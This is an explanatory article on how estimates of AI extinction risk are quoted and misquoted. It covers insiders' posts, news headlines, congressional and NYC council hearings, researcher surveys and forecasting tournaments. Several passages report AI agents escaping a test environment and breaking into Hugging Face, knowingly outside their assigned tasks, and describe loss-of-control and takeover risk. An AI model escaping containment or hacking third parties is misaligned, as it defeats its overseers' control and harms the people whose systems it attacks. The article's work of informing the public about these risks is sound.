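Two Axios editors gave readers the frankest warning. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), they told readers, and members of Congress in particular, that the insiders' warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise" but that they needed to know about them. They also wrote that nobody was warning of an imminent threat. That was out of date by the next morning, when Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted Paul Christiano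 on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Semafor's headline treated loss of control as extinction, but Christiano had said that most people could die if it happened, not that everyone would.

### What headlines and a petition changed

An Auton AI News article by Chen (2026) is headlined "10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon". The headline names the wrong man, sets the deadline nearly six years too early and omits "more than" before "10%". But the article itself correctly attributes the estimate to Hubinger and gives the timeframe as "within the next decade".

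Others made the same kind of mistake. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), quotes Hubinger correctly in the essay, but its summary has him saying "over 10% this decade". Novara Media's headline, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026), puts "Within a Decade" inside the quotation marks, as though Coxon had written it, while the article quotes his actual words. In all three cases, the mistake is in the part that search results and social media show on their own, and readers have to click through to see the correct version. A legislative aide skimming a list of headlines may therefore see only the mistake. Reporters often don't write their own headlines, which may explain some of these mistakes.

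Some coverage made a subtler change by presenting the belief as Coxon's own. A headline in Martindale (2026), *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, has a whistleblower who "says AI could 'kill us all' by 2030", and Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits* does much the same without the date. Coxon had attributed the belief to the people building AI. He very likely shares the fear, since he gave up his job over it. But colleagues can confirm or deny a claim about what they think, and Hubinger confirmed part of this one within hours. Readers lose that check when the claim is presented as Coxon's own prediction, which is only one more person's opinion about the future.

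Briefly News' *Shut It Down* makes three errors about Hubinger. It calls him a former employee, although he still leads a team at Anthropic and was describing the state of his current work. It calls ">10%", which is a lower bound, "a precise probability". The headline also puts "Shut It Down" in quotation marks beside his warning, although nothing like it appears in the post the article quotes. The nearest match is a comment from a member of the public, who joked that if AI started taking money from billionaires "they'd find a way to shut it down".

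The campaign site Care2 then addressed a version to Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune. *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent* has collected more than 29,000 signatures. The title presents one person's minimum as a figure agreed on by a group. The text doesn't repeat the 10% or name Hubinger, but its first sentence says Anthropic researchers warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030, so a senator's office would naturally conclude that insiders see a 10% chance of extinction by 2030. A later paragraph adds that "an Anthropic engineer publicly resigned" with a warning. This engineer is Coxon, who was already included among the researchers, so readers may well count him twice.

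The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from the news. Its entry for the resignation is *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). An AI system wrote the summary, which contains no probability, and the OECD asks people not to report such entries as its official view. A briefing note that cited "an AI hazard recorded by the OECD" would still look impressive, although the entry records only that a man left his job and explained why.

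### What politicians did with the warning

Members of Congress responded within days. Reuters quoted Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, as saying that Washington "needs to wake up and take this seriously". Cruz, a Republican whose committee oversees the Commerce Department, went on the television programme *The View* and pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks". Republican Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked the Speaker of the House to call a "special session on AI". According to NDTV, Representative Ted Lieu called the warning "exhibit number 739" for passing the AI Kill Switch Bill, which he already supported.

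Senator Bernie Sanders said even the people who build AI admit it "could threaten the future of humanity", and promised a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Common Dreams also quoted his ally in the House, Greg Casar, who called the situation an emergency and wanted hearings.

None of these statements includes Hubinger's 10% figure, and the reports of the lawmakers' responses don't mention a bill, letter or floor speech that cited it. The lawmakers relied on who was speaking. Sanders's paraphrase is more accurate than many of the headlines, because both posts support "could threaten the future of humanity". The clearest case of the figure reaching Congress is the Care2 petition, but the figure was wrong by then.

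President Trump said on Thursday 10 September that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction. Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026) reported that his priority was to stay ahead of China. PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he accepted that Sunday that AI needed some regulation, but blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces". Geo News followed with *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026). Hubinger hadn't predicted imminent extinction. His stated minimum, a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years, leaves up to a 90% chance that it doesn't, and he had said that current models pose little risk. Trump may have had other people in mind, but someone who had seen only the 2030 headlines would probably think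 "imminent" was fair.

### The number and the hacking incidents

The order of events doesn't strongly support the claim that a 10% warning pushed Congress into action, because AI systems had already been breaking into other people's computers.

Hubinger's number can't have caused the AI employees' letter or Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal test reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed hacks by their own systems. That month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The letter followed the escape of two OpenAI models from a test environment, Fortune (2026) reports. Sanders and Casar announced their ban the week before Coxon resigned.

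It is harder to tell what prompted Sanders's private briefing for senators on 16 September. News of it came out the day after the posts, but The Next Web reports that he wanted to discuss "the recent incident" (the Hugging Face breach), and one of his three speakers was Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated it. He also spoke of the "extraordinary dangers" of AI in general, so the posts may have encouraged senators to attend.

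Kelly's and Luna's statements look like reactions to the posts, but it is unclear whether they were reacting to a probability. Coxon's post, which gave no number, drew more than 110 million views by Axios' count, while the BBC put Hubinger's at more than 10 million. The counts come from slightly different moments, but most people who saw the original posts probably saw only Coxon's. Axios thinks the story became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger joined in, and that seems right. But Hubinger, a senior insider, both backed Coxon and gave a figure, so nobody can tell how much smaller the reaction would have been if he had stopped after "Jacob is correct here".

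### The Senate hearing of 30 September

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress while working at OpenAI, now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. On 30 September he testified to the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census. Josh Hawley chairs the subcommittee, and Andy Kim is its senior Democrat. Kokotajlo told them that AI already writes almost all the code at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the companies want it to carry out the whole research process. "I personally would guess about 50% chance by end of 2028," he said, according to his published testimony, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026).

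This forecast is clear in context but easy to misreport outside it. Kokotajlo gave a number and a date and called his forecast a guess, but he described the event in the preceding sentences, so "50% chance by end of 2028" could be about anything when quoted alone. A few minutes later, he called putting AI in charge of making AI "a recipe for disaster". A reporter who joined the two remarks would wrongly attribute to him a forecast of a 50% chance of disaster by the end of 2028.

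Turning his figure into a probability of catastrophe requires the chance of catastrophe if AI research is automated, which his talk doesn't include. If that chance were 20%, automation by the end of 2028 would contribute 0.50 × 0.20 = 10% to the total probability of catastrophe, and if it were 80%, 40%. Either way, the catastrophe might come years after 2028.

The event could also be defined more precisely. Kokotajlo described a future in which people are like the board of directors of a company made up entirely of AIs, which gives a fair idea of what he means by automated research. But in January 2029, somebody may still have to decide whether research counts as automated at a company with a few human researchers left.

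Most of his evidence came from the Hugging Face attack. He told the senators that about a thousand agents took part, that they knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and that OpenAI had given the outside evaluator METR six days on its premises to investigate one of several incidents. He didn't mention Coxon or Hubinger's 10% in his five-minute talk, which is another reason not to assume the number caused everything that followed it.

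### The New York City Council hearing of 5 October

The following Monday, all 51 members of the New York City Council met as one committee for the first time since 2022, to question AI researchers and companies and weigh 10 bills. Unlike Sanders's April panel, which only looked like a hearing, this was a real one. Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, reports that Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified remotely under subpoena. Coxon appeared voluntarily and in person.

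Coxon told the council, "On the current path, I think it is more likely than not that humanity ..." His probability of more than 50% applies to loss of control, which he said "could" lead to extinction. He gave no deadline, and his estimate is conditional on "the current path". *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) helps to explain that condition with Coxon's remark that things were more likely to spiral out of control without transparency and safeguards.

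Fortune's headline begins "It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control". It omits "On the current path" and "I think", which turns a conditional opinion into a flat forecast. The rest of the headline is about what "former AI insiders" testified, so a reader could easily assume that several of them made the forecast. The headline also omits extinction, and in that respect it is milder than Coxon's statement. The article (Gioino, 2026) quotes Coxon's full sentence in its second paragraph.

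Its first paragraph describes Coxon as "doubling down" on his September warning, which isn't quite right either. In September he described other people's belief that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In October he gave his own view about losing control, with no date, so the 2030 deadline should not be attached to it. BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’* took its headline from the other half of the sentence, keeping "could" but dropping the condition and "I think".

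Turner's figure needs a different check. Gioino and Stan both write that he "puts" the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", but neither reports that he said so to the council, and he may have given the figure elsewhere. The Next Web published its story about two hours after Fortune, in almost the same words, so it may not be an independent source. Before writing "Turner testified that", a reporter should check the recording to confirm that he said it.

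The four figures from this month of news look as if they belong in one ranking, until the events go in beside them:

| Speaker | Event | Time span | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, on X | AI kills all humans | Ten years, to September 2036 | None | More than 10% |
| Kokotajlo, in the Senate | Companies automate AI research | By the end of 2028 | None | About 50% |
| Coxon, at the council | Humanity loses control to AI | None | "On the current path" | More than 50% |
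| Turner, as reported | AI takeover | None reported | None reported | "Roughly one in three" |

Only Hubinger gives a probability of extinction. Coxon and Turner may be talking about nearly the same event. If so, they seem to disagree, but neither gives a time span, so it is hard to say by how much.

### Asking the companies for a number

Council Speaker Julie Menin asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said "I don't know", and added that it didn't matter whether the chance of a catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, since none of these was "remotely acceptable". Dwyer said companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer replied that the commitment to safety was what mattered.

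Stan reports that staff from all four companies could not put a number on the worst-case risk. Izaguirre quotes only Dwyer's answer. Dwyer gave the three percentages in it as examples, so "OpenAI puts the risk at 1 to 20%" would be false, but that line could easily turn up in a list a year later.

Menin had reason to be annoyed. Even if a company considers any of those levels unacceptable, it should still give the public its best guess, especially when one of Anthropic's team leaders had posted his a month before. But the question was easy to avoid. It specified no event or period, and "quantify the risk" in a worst case could mean how likely it is or how many people would die. A councillor could have asked instead, "What probability does your company give to AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2036 if nothing changes, and what is that based on?" If the company had replied that it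 had no estimate, that would have been a clear answer worth reporting.

Dwyer also said that OpenAI should train only models it can make an extremely strong case for controlling. That standard is easier to check than a percentage, because someone could have asked to see the case for the model OpenAI was training that week.

### Checks on deadline

One sentence can report Hubinger's estimate with its qualifications: "Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said on 8 September 2026 that he personally puts the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%, though he considers today's models low-risk." A reporter or legislative aide with very little time can report most other figures the same way.

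1. Open the post or the recording, and carry on past the quotation. Hubinger's remark about today's models was in a later post.
2. Write down who gave the number. If two people are in the story, give each a separate sentence.
3. Name the event in the speaker's own words. Loss of control, takeover, extinction and automated research are four different things.
4. Turn the deadline into a year. If the speaker gave none, say so, and don't borrow one from something they said last month.
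5. Keep "more than", "about", "I think" and every "if".
6. Read the headline, summary and social media post against the quotation last of all, after everyone has finished editing them.
7. If there isn't time for any of this, leave the number out and quote the words.

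## Checking a survey or tournament figure before quoting it

Katja Grace has led surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and many claims that begin "AI researchers think" go back to one of them. The newest published results are from 2023. In October 2025, Grace defended the surveys' method in an *FAQ* for AI Impacts, the research group behind them, and described the 2024 results as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) still used the 2023 answers to represent human researchers.

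In a more recent survey by a different group, more than half of the researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems), according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). The survey doesn't give a probability of catastrophe.

A survey figure needs different checks from one person's estimate because the organisers chose whom to ask, most of those people probably didn't reply, and somebody reduced the replies to a single number. Anyone quoting the figure should check, in this order, whom the organisers asked, how many answered, the exact question, its time span, whether the figure is a median or a mean, and how far apart the answers were. This usually takes about ten minutes with the original paper.

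### Whom the organisers asked and how many answered

For the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses didn't work. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people replied, 15% of those reached. The much smaller 2022 survey went to a random half of the authors at two conferences, and 738 people replied.

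These respondents are experts in AI research, but as far as Grace and colleagues know, they have no special skill at forecasting. Many may not have studied the danger either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that many of its respondents were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety.

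Asking only people who have studied the danger creates the opposite problem, because someone who thinks the risk is tiny is unlikely to spend a career studying it. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, five times the usual median among AI researchers. Both groups could be called experts, so anyone quoting a figure has to specify which group gave it.

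In the 2023 survey, 85% of the researchers invited didn't reply. About 38% of those who did, roughly 1,030 people, gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The share among everyone invited would be about 6% if all the nonrespondents had answered below 10%, and about 90% if they had all answered 10% or more. Neither extreme is believable, but we can't work out the true share from the response rate alone.

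AI Impacts offers several reasons to think that the silent majority would not change the picture much:

- The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so most people couldn't have accepted or declined because of their views on extinction.
- About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so people didn't leave in large numbers when extinction came up.
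- Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was a particular interest of theirs.
- Respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought had the same median as everyone else, 5%.

The last of these is the most convincing, since people who have hardly thought about a subject are unlikely to take a survey to promote their opinion of it. Grace accepts that safety researchers were probably more eager than others to take part. But people with a first degree from Asia were less likely than average to reply, and the median estimates for extinction or disempowerment were higher among those who did, so some of the bias lowers the survey's figures.

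The median is therefore fairly reliable. The mean is less so, because people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, and a few extra responses from them can raise the mean without moving the median.

A 15% response rate is not unusual. The median in one analysis of 199 surveys was 26%, but the rate tends to fall as the mailing list grows, and the expected rate is about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people.

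### The exact question and its time span

The 2023 survey included two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. For one, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

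The other question asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It had three versions, and each person saw one, chosen at random.

| Question | 2022 answers | 2022 median and mean | 2023 answers | 2023 median and mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by "future AI advances" | 149 | 5%, 15.7% | 1,321 | 5%, 16.2% |
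| The same, caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 162 | 10%, 20.5% | 661 | 10%, 19.4% |
| The same, caused by "future AI advances" within the next 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 655 | 5%, 14.4% |
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 559 | 5%, 14% | 2,704 | 5%, 9% |

None of the four questions is about extinction alone. AI Impacts counts this among the survey's most serious limitations and says there is some evidence that literal extinction was only a small part of what respondents had in mind. Some respondents wrote in other dangers when given the chance. The sentence "AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction" is therefore wrong for all four questions, but adding "or something similarly bad" would correct it.

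In both years, people asked about loss of control gave a median probability twice as high as people asked about AI causing a catastrophe in any way. This is odd, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways it could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. A campaigner can quote 10% and a sceptic 5% from the same survey, and both will be accurate.

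The mean was 16.2% with no deadline and 14.4% with a deadline of 100 years, a surprisingly small difference. Researchers may expect nearly all of the danger to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline. The second explanation is plausible, because other answers in the survey depended heavily on small changes of wording. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but it didn't reach 50% for machines being able to take over every *occupation* until 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks.

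Figures from other surveys can also mislead. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, found that experts gave a 31% chance of an outcome that was "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. That figure combines two categories, and only "extremely bad" comes close to extinction. For the Harvard event, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the organisers added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded" to the first question in the table and had people choose a band, such as 40 to 60%, instead of writing a number.

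Some surveys do not ask for a probability. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its own question with "our survey suggests not". The team asked more than 4,000 researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance and thinks a flood of fake news is nearly certain could reasonably answer "fake news". In Grace's 2023 survey, 86% of those asked said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while the median probability given for extinction or disempowerment was 5%. The two surveys are compatible, and the UCL conclusion goes further than an open question about people's biggest worry can support.

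### Median, mean and spread

Suppose eleven researchers give these probabilities of catastrophe, in per cent:

0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 50, 90

The median is the sixth answer, 5%. The mean is the total, 179, divided by 11, or about 16.3%. Without the two highest answers, the median is still 5%, but the mean drops to 39 ÷ 9, or about 4.3%, so those two answers nearly quadruple the mean. These answers are invented, but their median and mean nearly match those of the 1,321 researchers in the table's first row.

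The mean is still the sensible probability to adopt if you think each of the eleven is equally likely to be right, because it takes into account the small chance that the person who said 90% is right. The median is a better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. "The average AI researcher gives a 16% chance" presents the mean as the typical answer, when most of the researchers gave a much lower number.

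*The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that a 2023 survey found a mean of "14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". It correctly calls the figure a mean and gives the time span, but it omits the median, which was about a third as high, and doesn't mention that the question also covered disempowerment. It cites Wikipedia and PauseAI's list for the figure instead of the original paper, which has all the missing details in one table.

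People like round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5% or 10%, and a modest change in opinion can make the median jump from one to the other. In 2023, asking about loss of control doubled the median but raised the mean only from 16.2% to 19.4%. The means give a better idea of how much the two sets of answers differed.

A median and a mean together still don't show how much people disagree. Kauk calculates that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%. A report that gives only "5%" suggests that the field has a settled view, when these researchers disagreed widely.

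Close agreement wouldn't prove much either. Kauk put the same question to 241 AI language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations, and Kauk concludes that the answers probably echoed what people had written, including published polls. The result may therefore be less firm than it looks beside the human one, and citing it as independent support for the researchers may count their answers twice.

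Journalists can also hide disagreement when they summarise a result. Pillay (2024) wrote in TIME that the researchers in the 2023 survey "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research", but 70% of them thought society should give it more priority than it does.

### The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance

In 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, told audiences that half of AI researchers saw a 10% or greater chance of humans going extinct because we can't control AI. Other campaigners and commentators repeated the claim.

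The mention of control suggests that the claim comes from the second question in the table, which was in the 2022 survey. The median answer was 10%, so at least half of the people who answered gave 10% or more. But only 162 people answered, so "half of AI researchers" was about 81 people. The claim also left out the part of the question about disempowerment. Harris and Raskin restored that part in a New York Times essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, but they attributed the result to more than 700 researchers, roughly the number who took the survey as a whole.

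Critics said that only a handful of people answered the extinction questions, that most respondents skipped them, and that worried researchers were more likely to take part. AI Impacts replies that very few people skipped questions they were shown. The organisers showed each question to only a random part of the sample so that they could ask more questions overall, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. In 2023, 97% of respondents answered the question about extremely bad outcomes, and 95% answered one of the three versions about extinction or disempowerment.

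The reply disposes of the complaint about skipping. A random fifth of the respondents is a fair sample of them, but it is a small one. For a share of one half among 162 people, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 162) ≈ 0.077

or nearly 8 percentage points either way. The true share could easily have been 43% or 57%, before allowing for the researchers who never replied to the invitation.

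In the 2023 survey, four times as many people answered the same question, and the median was again 10%. Grace and colleagues report that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on which of the three versions they saw. The 51.4% must come from the loss-of-control version, the only one with a median of 10%. So Harris and Raskin's "half" was based on little evidence, but the larger sample supported it. It was still the highest of the available figures. On the question about extremely bad outcomes, which nearly everyone answered, the share giving at least 10% was 48% in 2022 and 38% in 2023.

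The difference between "at least 10%" and "more than 10%" also matters, because so many people answer exactly 10% that the second share could be a good deal smaller. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* says that roughly 40% of the survey's respondents gave a chance of *more than* 10%. The mistake is easy to make because Grace and colleagues themselves write "greater than 10%" in one sentence, although their abstract has "at least 10%" and their chart has "10% or higher".

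One sentence can hold almost all of these details. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a policy proposal, reports that 38% of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome that is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", if AI that can outperform humans at all tasks is developed. The sentence includes the group, share, threshold, wording and condition, and omits only the response rate. The proposal's writers used the 38% figure even though they want to halt the race to superintelligence and so had a reason to choose the more alarming 51.4%.

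Grace claims less for the survey than many people who quote it do. She calls the forecasts rough estimates, but says they disprove the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. The difference between 38% and 51% hardly affects that conclusion.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Over several months in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers to forecast threats to humanity. Participants worked first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. They read background material that included earlier estimates, explained their reasoning to one another, and could revise their forecasts throughout. Respondents to Grace's survey, by contrast, each spent about 15 minutes on it.

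The best-known result is the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The AI experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Participants also gave forecasts for earlier dates:

| AI causes human extinction by | AI experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

The two groups differed by a factor of about ten only in their forecasts for 2100, though people often quote that figure as if it applied generally. They disagreed far more about the near future, which matters most to a government deciding what to do this year.

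The six checks are just as useful here. The AI experts' 3% is the median of only 29 answers, far fewer than the 162 that critics of the "half" claim complained about. Estimates also varied widely within each group. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Most of the AI experts' estimates were between one in a thousand and near certainty. A difference of a few percentage points between medians is small compared with that spread.

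The organisers reported very little convergence after months of discussion, and the two groups remained furthest apart on AI. The institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and they spent weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Averaging two such groups produces a number that almost nobody in either group believes, so a report should give both medians.

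Wording also affected answers collected by the tournament organisers. As part of the same project, they asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was one in 30 million when others saw examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and answered in odds. AI Impacts argues that this doesn't undermine the researchers' answers, because the effect has been seen only once and because many researchers gave figures such as 10% or 50%, which can't all be attempts to express a tiny number. That seems right for the higher answers, but an answer of 1% is harder to interpret, since people may choose it just because it is the smallest whole number above zero.

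By 2025 the institute could check some of the tournament's short-term forecasts. Superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%; AI reached gold in July 2025. The experts were less wrong on this question, which slightly weakens the case for using the superforecasters' track record as a reason to prefer their 0.38% estimate. But the institute found no clear link between people's short-term accuracy and how likely they thought extinction was, so we can't use these results to decide which group to believe about 2100.

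Very small probabilities are particularly hard to check. If someone says 70% on a hundred different questions, about seventy of the events should happen if the forecaster is well calibrated. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions like these. Checking whether a forecast of one in a million is right or ten times too low would take millions of questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer new questions every few months. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth round, which includes forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive and how AI will affect society overall. For the first time, the institute also repeated a question from the first round, held in summer 2025. A panel measures changes of opinion better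 than separate surveys do, because a change in the results can't be entirely due to a change in who answered.

The institute's results still need checking against the questions the panel was asked. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) says the average expert gives a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. A reader who looked up the question objected that this summary misreports what the panel was asked. The institute's staff specialize in writing precise questions, so if their own summary can raise that doubt, a newspaper's summary of the results is worth checking too.

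### Survey figures in front of lawmakers

On 6 December 2023 the US Senate held a forum called "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", one of a series on AI that Senator Chuck Schumer organised. Two of the written statements, from people on different sides of the argument, contain no survey probability, even though the "half of AI researchers" claim had been circulating for most of that year and would have been an obvious thing to cite.

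Bourgon (2023), who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks the danger is extreme, told senators that if developers build smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment, "the most likely outcome" is human extinction. Bourgon states the condition clearly and presents the view that alignment is nowhere near solved as the institute's own assessment. But "most likely" is vague, because the most likely of several outcomes might have a 40% chance or a 95% one. The statement is also inconsistent about the chance of losing control of AI. Bourgon writes in a heading that loss of control "will result" from building such systems with anything like today's understanding, but later calls it the "likely outcome" unless there are strong global checks. A senator's aide could quote either phrase accurately, but the two give different impressions of how certain Bourgon was.

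Omaar (2023), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank much more sceptical of doomsday claims, quoted a survey about existential risk as saying that it was "no longer clear which AI risk scenarios experts find most plausible", but did not cite a probability from it. The quoted sentence seems to be the organisers' reason for running the survey, so the senators heard why experts were asked but not what they answered. Omaar concluded that some experts warn of the danger, others dismiss it, and policymakers can't know which group is right. The spread of answers in the 2022 survey would have supported that point with numbers.

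In the UK, Lord Strasburger said in January 2026 that a majority of researchers surveyed in 2022 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Whether he was right depends on which survey question is used. No majority gave at least 10% on the question about extremely bad outcomes. On the question about loss of control, which 162 researchers answered, at least half did, so he may well have been correct.

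"As bad as" extinction was a fair description of either question, and more careful than the many reports that mention only extinction. A bigger problem is that the figure was old. By the time he spoke, results from a survey with nearly four times as many respondents had been public for two years, and the share was down to 38% on the question that almost all of them answered.

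## Deciding whether to give a number at all

Experts' estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI vary so widely that some critics would keep them out of policymaking altogether. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in July 2024. They object to governments relying on such forecasts, because a government has to explain its policies to the people they burden, but they don't mind researchers making the forecasts or companies using them.

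Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to past cases, calculating from a theory, or asking for trust based on a track record. They argue that none of these works for AI extinction.

### Past cases and theories

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters call such a group of comparable cases a reference class, and choosing one always takes some judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a different choice might change a car insurer's estimate by 20%, which is good enough for insurance. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or whether people would lose control of it.

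Even thousands of past cases might not make an estimate reliable. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, uses terrorism as an example. Researchers who catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years found a regular pattern in how much rarer attacks become as the death toll rises. Extending that pattern to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack kills everyone in the next 50 years. titotal doesn't trust this result because the pattern had held over a thousandfold range of death tolls, and the calculation extends it across a further ten-millionfold range. If attacks in that further range became rarer even slightly faster than the pattern predicts, the chance could be a thousand times smaller.

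A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. There is no equivalent theory for AI catastrophe. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but that doesn't help them estimate whether people could control it.

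Forecasters sometimes make a rough estimate of an event's probability by splitting the event into steps and multiplying the probability of each. titotal recalls that in 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages of the Republican primaries. That put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 0.5^6, or about 2%, but he won it. The most likely mistake was treating the stages as independent, when a candidate who gets through the early ones has a better chance in the later ones. Forecasters can easily make the same mistake when they multiply the probabilities of steps leading to AI catastrophe.

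These objections are mostly right, but governments often have to judge dangers they can't measure. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, but defence ministries still have to decide which crises are most likely to lead to their use.

Writing down numbers also exposes contradictions. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of AI extinction at one in a million, and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic also says that such an attack would raise the first estimate to one in a thousand. The attack alone then contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, to the overall probability. That is ten times the sceptic's first estimate, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong. A sceptic who had only called the risk "negligible" and the attack "unlikely" would probably not have noticed the contradiction.

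### Two forecasters who differ only below 1%

A forecaster with no past cases and no theory can still ask people to trust a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record on ordinary questions reveals almost nothing about someone's skill with very rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of everything they forecast, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event.

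F is the better forecaster, but you would need an enormous number of forecasts to be 95% sure that F would get the better score. The number depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so forecasters score very badly when something they had almost ruled out happens.

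1. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which make up one in a hundred of their questions.
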